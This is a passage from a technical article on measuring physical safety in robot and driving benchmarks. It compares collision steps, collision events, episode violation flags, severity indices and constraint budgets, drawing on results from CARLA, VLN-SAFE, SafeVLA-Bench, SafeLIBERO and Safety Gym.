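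Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, simulate a robot that shares rooms with a person. At every step, they log contact with the room separately from contact with the person. Contact with the person ends the episode, so each episode can have at most one such event, and its duration is unknown.

### How CARLA counts a crash

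Driving simulators need the same rules, because a car that has hit something often keeps pushing against it. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024) counts only the first collision when a car continues forward after a crash and repeatedly hits the same obstacle in the same place.

The error can change a score considerably. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules for a public ranking on the CARLA driving simulator, a route's score is the percentage of the route that the car completed, multiplied by a penalty:

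$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}.$$

Here n_j is the number of infractions of type j and c_j is the weight of that type, which is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for another vehicle and 0.60 for a static object. A car that finishes its route and hits one vehicle scores 100 / 1.7 = 58.8. If the software logged the same crash three times, the score would be 100 / 3.1 = 32.3.

The criteria don't say when continued contact becomes a new infraction. An older CARLA benchmark does. CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Performance Metrics* lists these default settings:

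| Collision with | Impact threshold | Frames skipped after a collision starts | Frames of continued collision before it counts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles | 400 | 10 | 30 |
| Pedestrians | 300 | 5 | 100 |
| Anything else | 400 | 10 | 20 |

The documentation gives no unit for the threshold, and we can convert frames into seconds only if we know the simulator's frame rate. In the last column, a car that stays pressed against a wall gets another infraction after 20 frames, so a long press has a higher total cost than a tap, though far lower than it would have under a cost per frame. If one control step corresponds to one frame, A's scrape of 40 steps would count as 2 collisions.

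Rules for counting distinct collisions are easy to get wrong. The release notes for ScenarioRunner, CARLA's software for running and scoring traffic scenarios, record three changes to its collision test. Version 0.9.7 made the test ignore repeated "micro-collisions" with the same object. Version 0.9.9 fixed a bug that counted one collision as several if it pushed the vehicle a long way. Version 0.9.10 fixed the opposite bug, which made the test ignore repeated collisions with objects in the scene. The same driving may therefore get different collision counts in different versions.

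### Sliding and blocking in VLN-SAFE

Pham and colleagues' benchmark, VLN-SAFE, is unusual in reporting steps and events for the same episodes. Its main test has 1,839 episodes from R2R-CE, a set of indoor routes with written directions. An agent succeeds if it stops within 3 m of the goal. Pham and colleagues tested six published agents without retraining them. Seq2Seq and CMA are recurrent networks from 2020, StreamVLN and OmniNav are VLAs, and ETPNav and ETP-R1 plan over a graph of places.

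Each agent ran under two settings of the Habitat simulator. With sliding, an agent that walks into a wall moves along it. With blocking, the simulator cancels the move and the agent stays roughly where it was. Neither setting affects turning. In the table, "with contact" is the share of successful episodes that contain at least one collision step.

| Agent | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | With contact, sliding | With contact, blocking |
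|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% | 17.6% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% | 20.9% |

Under sliding, the usual setting, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful episodes include contact, and OmniNav has both the most successes and the largest share with contact. Blocking lowers that share for every agent except ETP-R1 because agents that would have slid past an obstacle now get stuck and fail, so their episodes no longer count as successes. The agents do not collide less. Of the episodes that succeed with contact under sliding, 44–91% fail under blocking, compared with 11–42% of those that succeed without contact.

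The counts per episode show how much more contact there is. Pham and colleagues give them under both settings for four of the agents:

| Agent | Steps, sliding | Steps, blocking | Events, sliding | Events, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 3.9 | 18.1 | 1.13 | 2.60 |
| ETPNav | 4.5 | 21.1 | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| StreamVLN | 26.0 | 201.5 | 5.98 | 46.78 |
| CMA | 27.2 | 299.8 | 1.54 | 3.63 |

Blocking multiplies CMA's collision steps by 11 but its events by only 2.4, because CMA keeps walking into the same wall. Its average event lasts 83 moves under blocking. StreamVLN's collision steps and events both rise about eightfold, and its events last about four moves with or without blocking. Only a forward move can register as a collision, so an agent that pushes against an obstacle, turns slightly and pushes again starts a new event each time. This probably explains StreamVLN's 47 events per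 episode, though Pham and colleagues do not break those events down.

Real data therefore show the same disagreement between units as the shelf example. CMA is 1.5 times as bad as StreamVLN when counted by collision steps under blocking, but StreamVLN is 13 times as bad as CMA when counted by events. ETPNav and ETP-R1 also swap ranks, by a smaller margin.

Some navigation software has no access to the simulator's collision flag and infers contact when a forward move leaves the agent in place. Pham and colleagues reproduced this detector with a movement threshold of 0.1 mm. With sliding enabled, it classified 77.7–87.6% of the R2R-CE episodes that contained contact as clean, because an agent that slides along a wall still moves. For ETP-R1, it found contact in 6.4% of successful episodes instead of 41.7%. The detector identifies stalls adequately, but an event count based on it would omit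 most scrapes.

### A guard that splits long presses

Pham and colleagues also built a collision guard, a program that checks each forward move before the agent makes it. The guard blocks the move if a depth camera shows less than 5 cm of clearance at the end of it, or if an earlier attempt from the same position and heading failed. It then looks for a clear heading, turns, takes one step and returns control to the agent. (Limits on the number of depth-based vetoes prevent it from trapping the agent.)

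Under blocking, the guard raised success by between 6.9 and 29.3 percentage points. Its effect on collisions depends on the unit:

| Agent | Steps, no guard | Steps, guard | Events, no guard | Events, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 18.1 | 3.2 | 2.60 | 2.65 |
| ETPNav | 21.1 | 3.0 | 2.15 | 2.51 |
| OmniNav | 18.7 | 7.1 | 3.36 | 6.27 |
| StreamVLN | 201.5 | 6.8 | 46.78 | 6.29 |
| CMA | 299.8 | 6.3 | 3.63 | 5.78 |

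With the guard, CMA has 98% fewer collision steps but 59% more collision events. The guard interrupts a long press, the agent replans, and it often touches something again a few moves later, so one press becomes several short contacts. Between 51% and 71% of the remaining events lie within 12 moves of another event. After merging these, Pham and colleagues get 0.95–2.81 events per episode, below each agent's count without the guard. But the counts without the guard appear to be the unmerged ones from the table. Merging would lower those too, especially StreamVLN's, so a fair comparison would merge events both with and without the guard.

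Pham and colleagues also tested the guard's two checks separately on ETP-R1:

| Guard | Steps | Events | Contact-free successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 2.60 | 29.1% |
| Memory of failed moves only | 4.4 | 3.51 | 29.1% |
| Depth check only | 13.2 | 2.05 | 39.2% |
| Both | 3.2 | 2.65 | 39.2% |

The percentages are shares of all episodes. Remembering failed moves removes three quarters of the collision steps, but it can't prevent the first contact at a new spot, so it adds events and leaves the number of clean episodes unchanged. The depth check lowers the event count by preventing some first contacts, but it removes only about a quarter of the collision steps. An engineer who counted only steps would keep the memory and might drop the depth check, while one who counted only events would do the reverse. Pham and colleagues recommend reporting both, which their results justify.

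These are counts of shortened moves in simulation. They don't measure force or damage, and Pham and colleagues have not tried the guard on a physical robot. Their data can't show whether several short contacts harm a wall less than one long press.

### Adding severity to each event

People report accidents as events, so a count of collision events, such as "three collisions in 100 m", is easy to understand and compare with a person's driving record. Beerwerth and colleagues report collisions per 100 m of travel for this kind of comparison, and CARLA's leaderboard reports infractions per kilometre.

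The weakness of counting events is that each one adds the same cost, however long it lasts. CMA's presses of 83 moves and a one-step tap each count as 1, so once contact has begun, a policy trained on this cost does not reduce it by letting go. The count also ignores force. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) records how much each at-fault collision changes a simulated driver's velocity, because two drivers can have the same collision rate when one taps cars in a car park and the other crashes at speed. Test software from Foretellix grades each vehicle in a crash from S0 to S3, using the change in velocity and the side of the vehicle that took the force.

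A robot arm can use peak force in the same way, but the peak may come several steps after the event starts. To avoid waiting, let M_t be the highest force so far in the current event, with M_t = 0 whenever there is no event, and charge only the increase:

$$M_t = z_t \max(M_{t-1}, F_t), \qquad c_t = z_t\,(M_t - M_{t-1}).$$

The costs within an event add up to its peak force. With the forces from the previous section, 220 N for A and 450 N for B, the total cost is 880 N for A's four events and 4,500 N for B's ten. A steady press adds no cost after the first step, so a long press still needs a separate cost for its duration, or a rule like CARLA's that counts it again after a set time.

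The merging window still affects this total, because each new event starts from zero force. A window of 0.25 s lowers A's total from 880 N to 660 N for the same arm motion. Once the contact record exists, recomputing the ranking with a few windows, such as 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 s, takes little work. If the order of two policies changes with the window, the event count alone is weak evidence that either is safer.

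## Flagging episodes that contain any violation

The episode flag V is 1 if harmful contact occurs at any step of the episode and 0 otherwise. Averaging it over N episodes gives the violation rate, the share of episodes with a flag of 1:

$$V = \max_{0 \le t < T} h_t, \qquad \text{violation rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i.$$

Some benchmarks report the complement, the share of episodes without a violation, and call it a safety rate or a collision avoidance rate.

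The rate is popular partly because it is easy to read. "22% of episodes contained a violation" makes sense to someone who doesn't know the control frequency, and it can be reported beside a success rate. It also needs little equipment. Fan and colleagues assigned flags from video on the SO-101 arm, which has no force sensing. Of 26 successful episodes, 4 were unsafe, and in each of these the package slipped or dropped early but still landed in the box.

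Flicker in contact detection barely affects the flag. The press that read 210, 195, 205, 190 and 215 N counts as three events or one, depending on the rule, but V is 1 in both cases. False contacts are a bigger problem, because one spurious step sets V to 1 and later clean steps don't reset it. That is why ignoring one-step force violations lowered the violation rates so much. One LIBERO starting scene has a contact above 200 N in its first recorded frame, so twelve episodes counted as unsafe before the policy had done anything. Longer episodes also have higher violation rates because they leave more time for a first violation.

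A violation rate is a proportion, so it comes with a standard confidence interval. Fan and colleagues use the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of episodes and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. OpenVLA-7B, an older VLA, was safe in 156 of 200 episodes (78.0%) on one group of LIBERO tasks, with an interval from 71.8% to 83.2%. If a policy is safe in all 20 episodes of a single task, the interval is 83.9% to 100%, so a true violation rate of 16% is still plausible.

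### Eight rules behind one flag

SafeVLA-Bench computes its flag from eight rules.

| Rule | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force between arm and furniture | 200 N |
| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N |
| Force of any contact | 200 N |
| Movement of an object that is not part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of a carried object | 15° |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm |
| Joint torque | 87 N·m |
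| Arm touching itself | none allowed |

An episode is safe only if it satisfies every applicable rule at every step. A rule doesn't apply where the task requires breaking it. For example, sliding a wine bottle into a rack takes a tilt of about 60°, so the tilt rule doesn't apply to that task. On average, 4.4 to 5.2 rules apply to a task, depending on the task group.

A single violation of any rule is enough to flag an episode, so adding a rule can raise the violation rate but never lower it. On LIBERO's long tasks, the VLA π0.5 broke the force rule in 22.5% of episodes, the movement rule in 6.0% and the tilt rule in 6.5%. These add up to 35.0%, but only 30.5% of the episodes were unsafe, because some broke more than one rule.

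Fan and colleagues ran 18 policies on LIBERO and 9 on RoboCasa-365, for a total of 27 policy-benchmark entries from 24 distinct policies. No policy broke the torque rule or the slip rule in any of the 22,500 episodes, so every flag came from the other six rules. On the real SO-101, though, slips occurred in 6 of the 28 episodes in which the arm lifted its target. The video standard was stricter, since it counted any visible slide, but the simulated rule may still be missing some slips.

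### What to divide by

Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a VLA from the electronics company Xiaomi, has the highest success rate on RoboCasa-365. The published rates for its 900 episodes give these counts:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 398 | 339 | 737 |
| Failure | 53 | 110 | 163 |
| Total | 451 | 449 | 900 |

We can compute four rates of unsafe behaviour from this table:

- 449 of 900 episodes were unsafe, a violation rate of 49.9%.
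- 339 of 900 episodes were successful but unsafe. Fan and colleagues call this share, 37.7%, the success-but-unsafe rate (SBU).
- 339 of 737 successes were unsafe, or 46.0%.
- 110 of 163 failures were unsafe, or 67.5%.

A buyer can use the violation rate to see how often the robot will do something harmful. Someone who sees only that the robot finished can use the share of successes that are unsafe to judge how likely it is that something went wrong on the way. SBU measures how many unsafe episodes a benchmark would record as plain successes.

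A policy can lower its SBU by failing more often, which is a drawback for a safety score. OpenVLA-7B has the lowest SBU on LIBERO, 10.8%, compared with 17.0% for VLA-Adapter, a newer and more capable policy. But 22.6% of OpenVLA-7B's episodes are unsafe, compared with 18.0% of VLA-Adapter's. OpenVLA-7B fails in 30.6% of its episodes, and 39% of those failures are unsafe.

A different drawback of dividing by successes is that the set of successes changes with the policy and the test conditions. In the navigation tests of Pham and colleagues, for example, blocking lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, so the share of successes with contact is computed over fewer episodes than under sliding.

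A robot can lower its violation rate by doing nothing. Fan and colleagues checked for this by counting the episodes in which the robot never touched anything. There were no such episodes in 70 of the 81 combinations of policy and task group, and the highest share in any combination was 7.2%.

### Four outcomes instead of two

Lyu and colleagues avoid the choice of denominator by sorting every episode into one of four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. An episode is unsafe if any safety score drops below zero at any step, so time in the warning zone doesn't count. The four shares add up to 1, and a reader can compute any of the rates above from them. For the four policies they tested fully, the results are:

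| Policy | All failures | Safe failures | Unsafe share of successes | Unsafe share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 0.52 | 0.37 | 12.5% | 28.8% |
| RDT | 0.60 | 0.34 | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| DP | 0.66 | 0.34 | 29.4% | 48.5% |
| ACT | 0.68 | 0.31 | 37.5% | 54.4% |

ACT fails more often than OpenVLA-oft but has fewer safe failures, so caution does not explain its higher failure rate. More than half of its failures are unsafe. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern, with rule violations in 58% of failed episodes and 22% of successful ones. A benchmark that checks safety only in successful episodes therefore misses the failed episodes, where violations are more common.

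Lyu and colleagues also combine the flag with their cumulative cost. In their safety-adjusted success rate, an unsafe success scores 0 and a safe success scores exp(−CC/T), where CC is the episode's cumulative cost and T its number of steps. A safe success with many near misses scores less than 1. The adjustment lowers OpenVLA-oft's safe success rate from 0.42 to 0.35 and ACT's from 0.20 to 0.12, but doesn't change the order of the four policies.

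### Collision avoidance on SafeLIBERO

SafeLIBERO adds household objects as obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target (Level I) and one with it in the arm's path (Level II). Each version has 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600. A collision doesn't end an episode, so a robot can hit the obstacle and still succeed.

*VLSA* flags each episode that contains any collision and reports the share without one as the collision avoidance rate. π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes and succeeded in 57.8%. Adding AEGIS, a filter that corrects π0.5's actions when the gripper gets too close to an obstacle, raised collision avoidance to 68.9% and success to 67.5%.

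*VLSA* reports the success rate and the collision-free rate separately, so we can only give a range for the share of episodes that succeeded but included a collision. For π0.5, that share is at least 40.7%, if every collision-free episode succeeded, and at most 57.8%, if every successful episode included a collision. For AEGIS, it is between 0% and 31.1%.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the success rate, the collision rate and the share of episodes that were both successful and collision-free. On the Level I tasks in the Spatial group, π0.5 succeeded in 67.5% of episodes, collided in 86.5% and succeeded without a collision in 13.5%. Every collision-free episode was therefore a success, and 80% of the successes included a collision.

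The joint rate can also rank two methods in the opposite order from the collision rate. On the Level II tasks in the Goal group, Park and colleagues compared a filter that fixes the obstacle's position at the start with one that updates it at every step. The fixed filter had collisions in fewer episodes (36.0%, compared with 41.0%), but it also succeeded safely in fewer episodes (36.5%, compared with 52.0%).

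*SafeDojo* (2026) reports success and safe success for seven methods on SafeLIBERO, all starting from the same VLA. These are four of them on Level I:

| Method | Success | Safe success | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained for success only | 54.12% | 39.88% | 26.3% |
| SafeVLA, trained under a cost budget | 54.25% | 45.00% | 17.1% |
| AEGIS, filter only | 32.38% | 28.50% | 12.0% |
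| SafeDojo, trained in a learned simulator | 64.50% | 53.25% | 17.4% |

PPO and SafeVLA have almost the same success rate and differ only in safe success rate. AEGIS has the smallest unsafe share of successes but also the lowest safe success rate of the seven methods. AEGIS may do so much worse here than in *VLSA* because the base policy is not π0.5.

### Success rank and safety rank

Each of the fifteen LIBERO policies with success rates above 90% was unsafe in 18–28% of its episodes. VLA-Adapter was the safest, with a violation rate of 18.0% and a success rate of 97.6%.

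Success rates are a weak guide to which policy is safer. Across all task groups, Kendall's τ between the success and safety rankings was 0.53, but much of that agreement exists because some task groups are harder on both measures. Within a single group, τ was 0.34. The most successful policy was also the safest in only two of the five groups.

On RoboCasa-365, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranks first of nine policies by success and sixth by safety. I wouldn't read much into sixth place, because the 95% interval for its safety rate runs from 46.9% to 53.4% and contains the rates of six of the other eight policies. Better evidence comes from the five policies tested on the same set of starting scenes. Their success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while their safety rates stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. For each of these policies, about half of the successes were unsafe.

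The tasks themselves may cause some of the violations. Fan and colleagues found that on 26 of the 58 tasks where at least three policies succeeded, even the safest policy had some unsafe successes. On one task, moving an item from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode of every policy contained a violation. The flag can't separate the policies' successes on such a task, and it doesn't show whether the task can't be done without a violation or whether no policy has learned to do it safely.

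### How deep the worst violation goes

The flag, like any yes-or-no cost, treats 201 N and 500 N alike, and it also treats one tap and ten alike. The Violation Severity Index (VSI), already described for contact force, addresses the first problem by scoring the depth of the worst violation of any rule. For each rule, let x be the largest value reached in the episode, L the limit and S the value that counts as severe:

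$$d = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\max(0,\; x - L)}{S - L}\right), \qquad v = \max_{\text{rules}} d, \qquad \text{VSI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i.$$

The severe value is twice the limit for force, movement, tilt and torque, and 5 cm for slips. Suppose an episode has a contact of 201 N, another object that moves 8 mm and a tilt of 18°. The depths are 0.005, 0.6 and 0.2, so the episode scores 0.6, the largest of the three. A 500 N impact scores 1. Ten taps at 300 N score 0.5, the same as one tap, because the index doesn't account for repetition.

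Safe episodes score 0, so VSI equals the violation rate multiplied by the average score of the unsafe episodes. Three policies on RoboCasa-365 show why both factors matter:

| Policy | Success | SBU | Violation rate | VSI | Average score of unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4% | 12.3% | 55.9% | 0.318 | 0.57 |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 19.8% | 48.8% | 0.195 | 0.40 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2% | 26.3% | 59.3% | 0.268 | 0.45 |

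Fan and colleagues use π0 and π0.5 to argue that violation frequency and severity can rank policies differently. π0 has the lowest SBU of all nine policies and the highest VSI, while π0.5 has a higher SBU and the lowest VSI. These figures are correct, but much of the disagreement comes from the denominators, because SBU excludes unsafe failures, VSI includes them, and π0 fails two thirds of the time. When frequency is measured by violation rate, π0 is worse than π0.5 on both frequency and severity.

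Comparing π0 with GR00T-N1.5 avoids this problem. GR00T-N1.5 is unsafe slightly more often, but its violations are shallower, so its VSI is lower. The violation rates differ by only 3.4 points, a small gap for 900 episodes each, so the pair is modest evidence that the two measures can rank policies differently. The reversal is clearer between the two benchmarks. Unsafe successes make up 17.9% of episodes on LIBERO and 25.1% on RoboCasa-365, but unsafe successes with the maximum score of 1 make up 7.1% on LIBERO and 4.5% on RoboCasa-365.

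The index also depends on how it treats rules that have no natural scale. An arm that touches itself scores 1, whether the contact is light or hard. OpenVLA-7B's arm touched itself in 7.1% of its LIBERO episodes, which accounts for 0.071 of the model's VSI of 0.174.

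## Setting a budget and saying what it permits

The budget d caps the average total cost of an episode, so its unit is whatever unit the cost has. For the arm at the shelf, which runs at 20 Hz for 600 steps, a budget of 25 could mean any of these:

| Cost | What a budget of 25 permits in an average episode |
|---|---|
| 1 per collision step | 1.25 s of contact, 4.2% of the episode |
| 1 per collision event | 25 separate collisions, one every 1.2 s |
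| 1 per second of contact | 25 s of contact, 83% of the episode |
| Episode flag | anything |

The average of the flag can't exceed 1, so a flag budget has to be below 1 to have any effect. A flag budget of 0.25 allows a violation in one episode out of four.

### Where 25 comes from

The number 25 goes back at least to Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to targets, presses buttons or pushes a box around hazards. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei set the budget d to 25 for every constrained method they tested. The cost was 1 at each step with an unsafe interaction, however many hazards were involved, and 0 otherwise, summed without discounting. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so the budget allowed unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of them. Not all of those steps were collisions, since some hazards were circles on the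 floor that the robot could enter without touching anything.

Safety Gym does not set a threshold. Ray and colleagues leave that choice to the system's designer and treat d as a parameter of the experiment. They used the same value for three robots and two levels of difficulty, and it was much more restrictive in some settings than in others. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard learning method with a Lagrange multiplier added to enforce the budget, earned 35% of the reward of its unconstrained version on the easier level and 13% on the level with more hazards. With a four-legged robot it earned no reward, which Ray and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning to walk safely.

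Other researchers kept the cost limit of 25. It appears in the example code in *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for SafePO, a library of safe learning algorithms. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use it in *Seeing Before Colliding* for a simulated racing car. Their episodes also last 1,000 steps, at 25 Hz, and each step in contact with a barrier adds 1 to the cost, so the car may touch barriers for one second in a 40-second episode.

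Their results show that a budget's strictness depends on the task. Ordinary PPO, trained with no budget, had an average cost of 0 on an empty track, 217 on a track with four cones and 269 on one with eight concrete barricades. A budget of 25 has no effect on the empty track and requires cuts of 88% and 91% on the others. On a manipulation task with 300 steps, the same budget would allow contact in 8.3% of steps, over three times the share that Safety Gym allowed.

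### From a step budget to a share of episodes

Someone who reads "at most 25 collision steps" may really want to know how often the robot will hit something. For a cost of 0 or 1 per step, the flag, the event count and the step count of any episode obey

$$V \;\le\; N_{\text{events}} \;\le\; C_{\text{steps}}.$$

With no contact, all three are 0. With contact, the flag is 1 and there is at least one event, and each event lasts at least one step. Since the order holds in every episode, it also holds for the averages:

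$$P(\text{any violation}) = \mathbb{E}[V] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[N_{\text{events}}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[C_{\text{steps}}].$$

Merging contacts across short gaps does not break the chain, because an episode with contact still has at least one event. The chain can break if the event count drops brief contacts but the flag includes them, since an episode can then have a flag of 1 and no events. It can also break if each object has its own record, since an arm that touches three jars in the same step then has three events in one collision step.

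A second inequality, Markov's, limits how many episodes can be bad. If C is an episode's total cost and k is any positive number, then

$$P(C \ge k) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{k} \;\le\; \frac{d}{k}.$$

The first part holds because a share p of episodes, each with a cost of at least k, adds at least pk to the average. The second part holds whenever the policy meets its budget.

With a budget of 25 collision steps per episode on average, up to a quarter of episodes could have 100 or more. In a 1,000-step episode like Safety Gym's, one episode in 40 could consist of contact from the first step to the last. With k = 1, the bound on the share of episodes with any contact is 25, which limits nothing because a share can't exceed 1. A step budget limits that share only if the budget is below 1. For example, a budget of 0.1 guarantees that at most 10% of episodes contain contact.

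Both inequalities also apply to published results. Zhang and colleagues' safety-trained policy had an average cost of 0.372 per episode on the pick-up task. Every violation costs at least 1, so at most 37.2% of its test episodes contained one. On the object-finding task the average was 1.854, which is too high to rule out a violation in every episode.

Tetteh and Fleming report the share of test episodes whose cost exceeded 4d, which they call the catastrophe rate. In simulated traffic, their method lowered this rate from 41% to 26% over 100 episodes. By Markov's inequality, the average cost was above 0.41 × 4d = 1.64d before and above 0.26 × 4d = 1.04d after. The drop in catastrophes is real progress, but even the improved policies exceeded the budget on average in these tests.

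We can also convert a flag budget into steps. An unsafe episode of T steps has at most T collision steps, so if a share p of episodes is unsafe, the average number of collision steps per episode is at most pT. For the shelf arm, a flag budget of 0.05 guarantees an average of at most 30 collision steps, and guaranteeing at most 25 would require a flag budget of about 0.04.

### SafeVLA's limit of 2.32

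Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost on the object-finding task, instead of using 25. FLaRe, the method trained for success alone, settled at a cost of 11.5982 on that task, so the limit is 2.31964. This exact value appears in the example training command in their code repository.

A robot meets this limit if it adds 2 to its cost in every episode, or if it adds 231 in one episode out of a hundred and nothing in the other 99. At a cost of 1 per step, 231 means 231 steps of collision, more than a third of the longest permitted episode (600 actions). The safety-trained policy did much better than the limit required. In Zhang and colleagues' plot of test episodes, which probably shows this task, none of its episodes cost more than 10, whereas with an average of 1.854, up to 16.9% could have.

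To choose the percentage, Zhang and colleagues trained on the object-finding task with limits of 10%, 20% and 50% of FLaRe's cost, or 1.16, 2.32 and 5.80. Stricter limits led to lower costs, so the limit does control the policy's behaviour. They note that the 10% limit might slightly reduce success and describe 20% as a balance. The choice therefore depends on how much a stricter limit reduces task success. It doesn't establish how much harm a cost of 2.32 represents, or whether a household would accept it.

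### Limits from a baseline and limits from tolerable harm

Zhang and colleagues set the limit relative to a baseline to avoid an arbitrary absolute number, and they note that this is common in safe reinforcement learning. The method is useful because it adapts to tasks where some contact is hard to avoid, requires a definite improvement over existing practice, and needs only a trained baseline and a percentage.

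However, the choice of baseline is arbitrary, and it changes the limit even when the furniture and the robot stay the same. FLaRe's cost in the final tests was 12.356, and 20% of that is 2.47. Poliformer, a policy trained by reinforcement learning alone, had a cost of 9.218 on the same task. That would give a limit of 1.84, which the safety-trained policy's 1.854 would narrowly exceed. One version of SPOC, the imitation-trained model family that Zhang and colleagues started from, receives ground-truth object detections and had a cost of 23.544, which would give a limit of 4.71.

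A relative limit also allows more harm on tasks where the baseline is worse. FLaRe's test cost for finding and then picking up an object was 43.364, so a 20% limit there would be about 8.7, three and a half times the limit for only finding an object. Zhang and colleagues probably set the limit separately for each task, since the safety-trained policy's cost of 8.084 would otherwise be far over it. Part of the difference is justified because the task is longer and harder. But how much harm a family would accept from a robot that fetches things doesn't depend on FLaRe's cost.

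The alternative is to start from the harm that people would tolerate and work back to the unit of the cost. Suppose a household robot does 20 tasks a day, about 600 a month, and its owner accepts one breakage a month:

1. The budget for breakages is 1/600, or 0.0017 per task.
2. If tests show that one collision in 50 breaks something, the budget for collision events is 50/600, or 0.083 per task.
3. If a collision lasts four control steps on average, the budget for collision steps is about 0.33 per task.

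By the chain of inequalities, an event budget of 0.083 also means that at most 8.3% of tasks involve any collision. The second step is the least reliable, because the share of collisions that break something depends on the home and on how the robot moves, and it changes with training. A policy that learns to avoid gentle contacts but not hard ones can meet the event budget and still break more than one thing a month, so the engineer has to measure the share again after training.

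Testing the breakage budget directly takes many tasks. A robot that breaks something in one task out of 600 on average has a 37% chance of completing 600 tasks without a breakage. The collision budget is much easier to check, because a robot at that limit would have about 17 collisions in 200 tasks.

A limit based on tolerable harm can be impossible to meet, as it may be on Fan and colleagues' drawer task, where no policy succeeded without a violation. The engineer might then change the gripper, slow the arm down or drop the task before considering a looser budget. A percentage of a baseline is good enough for comparing training methods on a benchmark, but the budget for a robot that will work in someone's kitchen should be based on tolerable harm.

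### Discounting and late harm

Zhang and colleagues discount the cost in their constraint, with γ = 0.99. A violation at step 300 therefore has a weight of 0.049, so twenty violations at that step add less to the total cost than a single violation at step 0.

For the shelf arm, discounting at 0.99 reduces the cost of policy A's 43 collision steps to 12.2 and that of policy B's 10 to 1.5. With a budget of 20 collision steps, A's scrape exceeds the budget if the cost is a plain sum, but not if the cost is discounted.

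The effect is stronger late in an episode. The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 however long the episode lasts, so a discounted budget of 100 or more permits contact at every step. With a discounted budget of 25 and a 1,000-step episode, a robot that is in contact from the start can stay in contact for 28 steps. If it first touches something at step 138, it can stay in contact until the end, for 862 collision steps. Under a discounted limit of 2.32, a robot in Zhang and colleagues' setting could keep colliding from step 365 to the end of every 600-step episode.

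Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, give a formula that makes the loosening visible. They track the budget that remains after each step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \frac{\delta_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Here δ_t is the budget left at step t, starting from δ_0 = d. Dividing by γ makes the remaining budget grow by about 1% at every step with no cost. A robot that starts with 2.32 and touches nothing for 300 steps then has a budget of 47 for the rest of the episode, discounted from that point.

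A budget for physical harm should normally limit a plain, undiscounted sum. If a robot always works for 30 s, breaking a glass in the last second does as much harm as breaking it in the first. A fixed discount factor γ also covers half as many seconds if the control frequency doubles. Discounting would be right if each step had a 1% chance of ending the episode, because later contacts would then be less likely to happen.

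Zhang and colleagues' reported cost is a plain sum, although their constraint is discounted. Which one their training enforced depends on the number that goes into the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost that rises when the policy is over budget. The evidence points to the plain sum. They computed the limit from FLaRe's cumulative cost, which they define without discounting, and they plot the policy's average cumulative cost against that limit during training. They also list OmniSafe, a library for safe reinforcement learning, as part of their training software. The update in OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* is

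$$\lambda' = \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - J_c^{*}),$$

in which η sets how fast the multiplier λ moves, J_c stands for the average cost per episode and J_c* for the limit. No discount factor appears in it, and the source code of OmniSafe takes J_c from the logged costs of whole episodes. The limit of 2.32 therefore probably means 2.32 undiscounted units of cost, though only the code of the training run could settle it.

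The factor of 0.99 still affects training through the estimates of future cost, which discount from the current step instead of from the start of the episode. In the estimate at step 295, a contact at step 300 has a weight of 0.95, so the policy can still learn to avoid late collisions.

### Limits on more than the average

A budget on the mean treats rare severe harm and frequent mild harm as equal, an objection that Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, raise against the standard formulation. Consider three robots that each run 100 episodes:

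- The frequent scraper has 2 collision steps in every episode.
- The occasional scraper has 20 collision steps in each of 10 episodes and none in the rest.
- The rare scraper has 200 collision steps in one episode and none in the rest.

All three average 2 collision steps, so all three meet a limit of 2.32. Other constraints separate them. The limits in this table are examples, and C is the number of collision steps in an episode:

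| Constraint | Formula | Frequent | Occasional | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 2.32$ | meets (2) | meets (2) | meets (2) |
| Chance | $P(C \ge 10) \le 0.05$ | meets (0) | fails (0.10) | meets (0.01) |
| Tail average | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}(C) \le 25$ | meets (2) | meets (20) | fails (40) |
| Every episode | $P(C \le 10) = 1$ | meets | fails | fails |
| Every step | $\max_t h_t = 0$ | fails | fails | fails |

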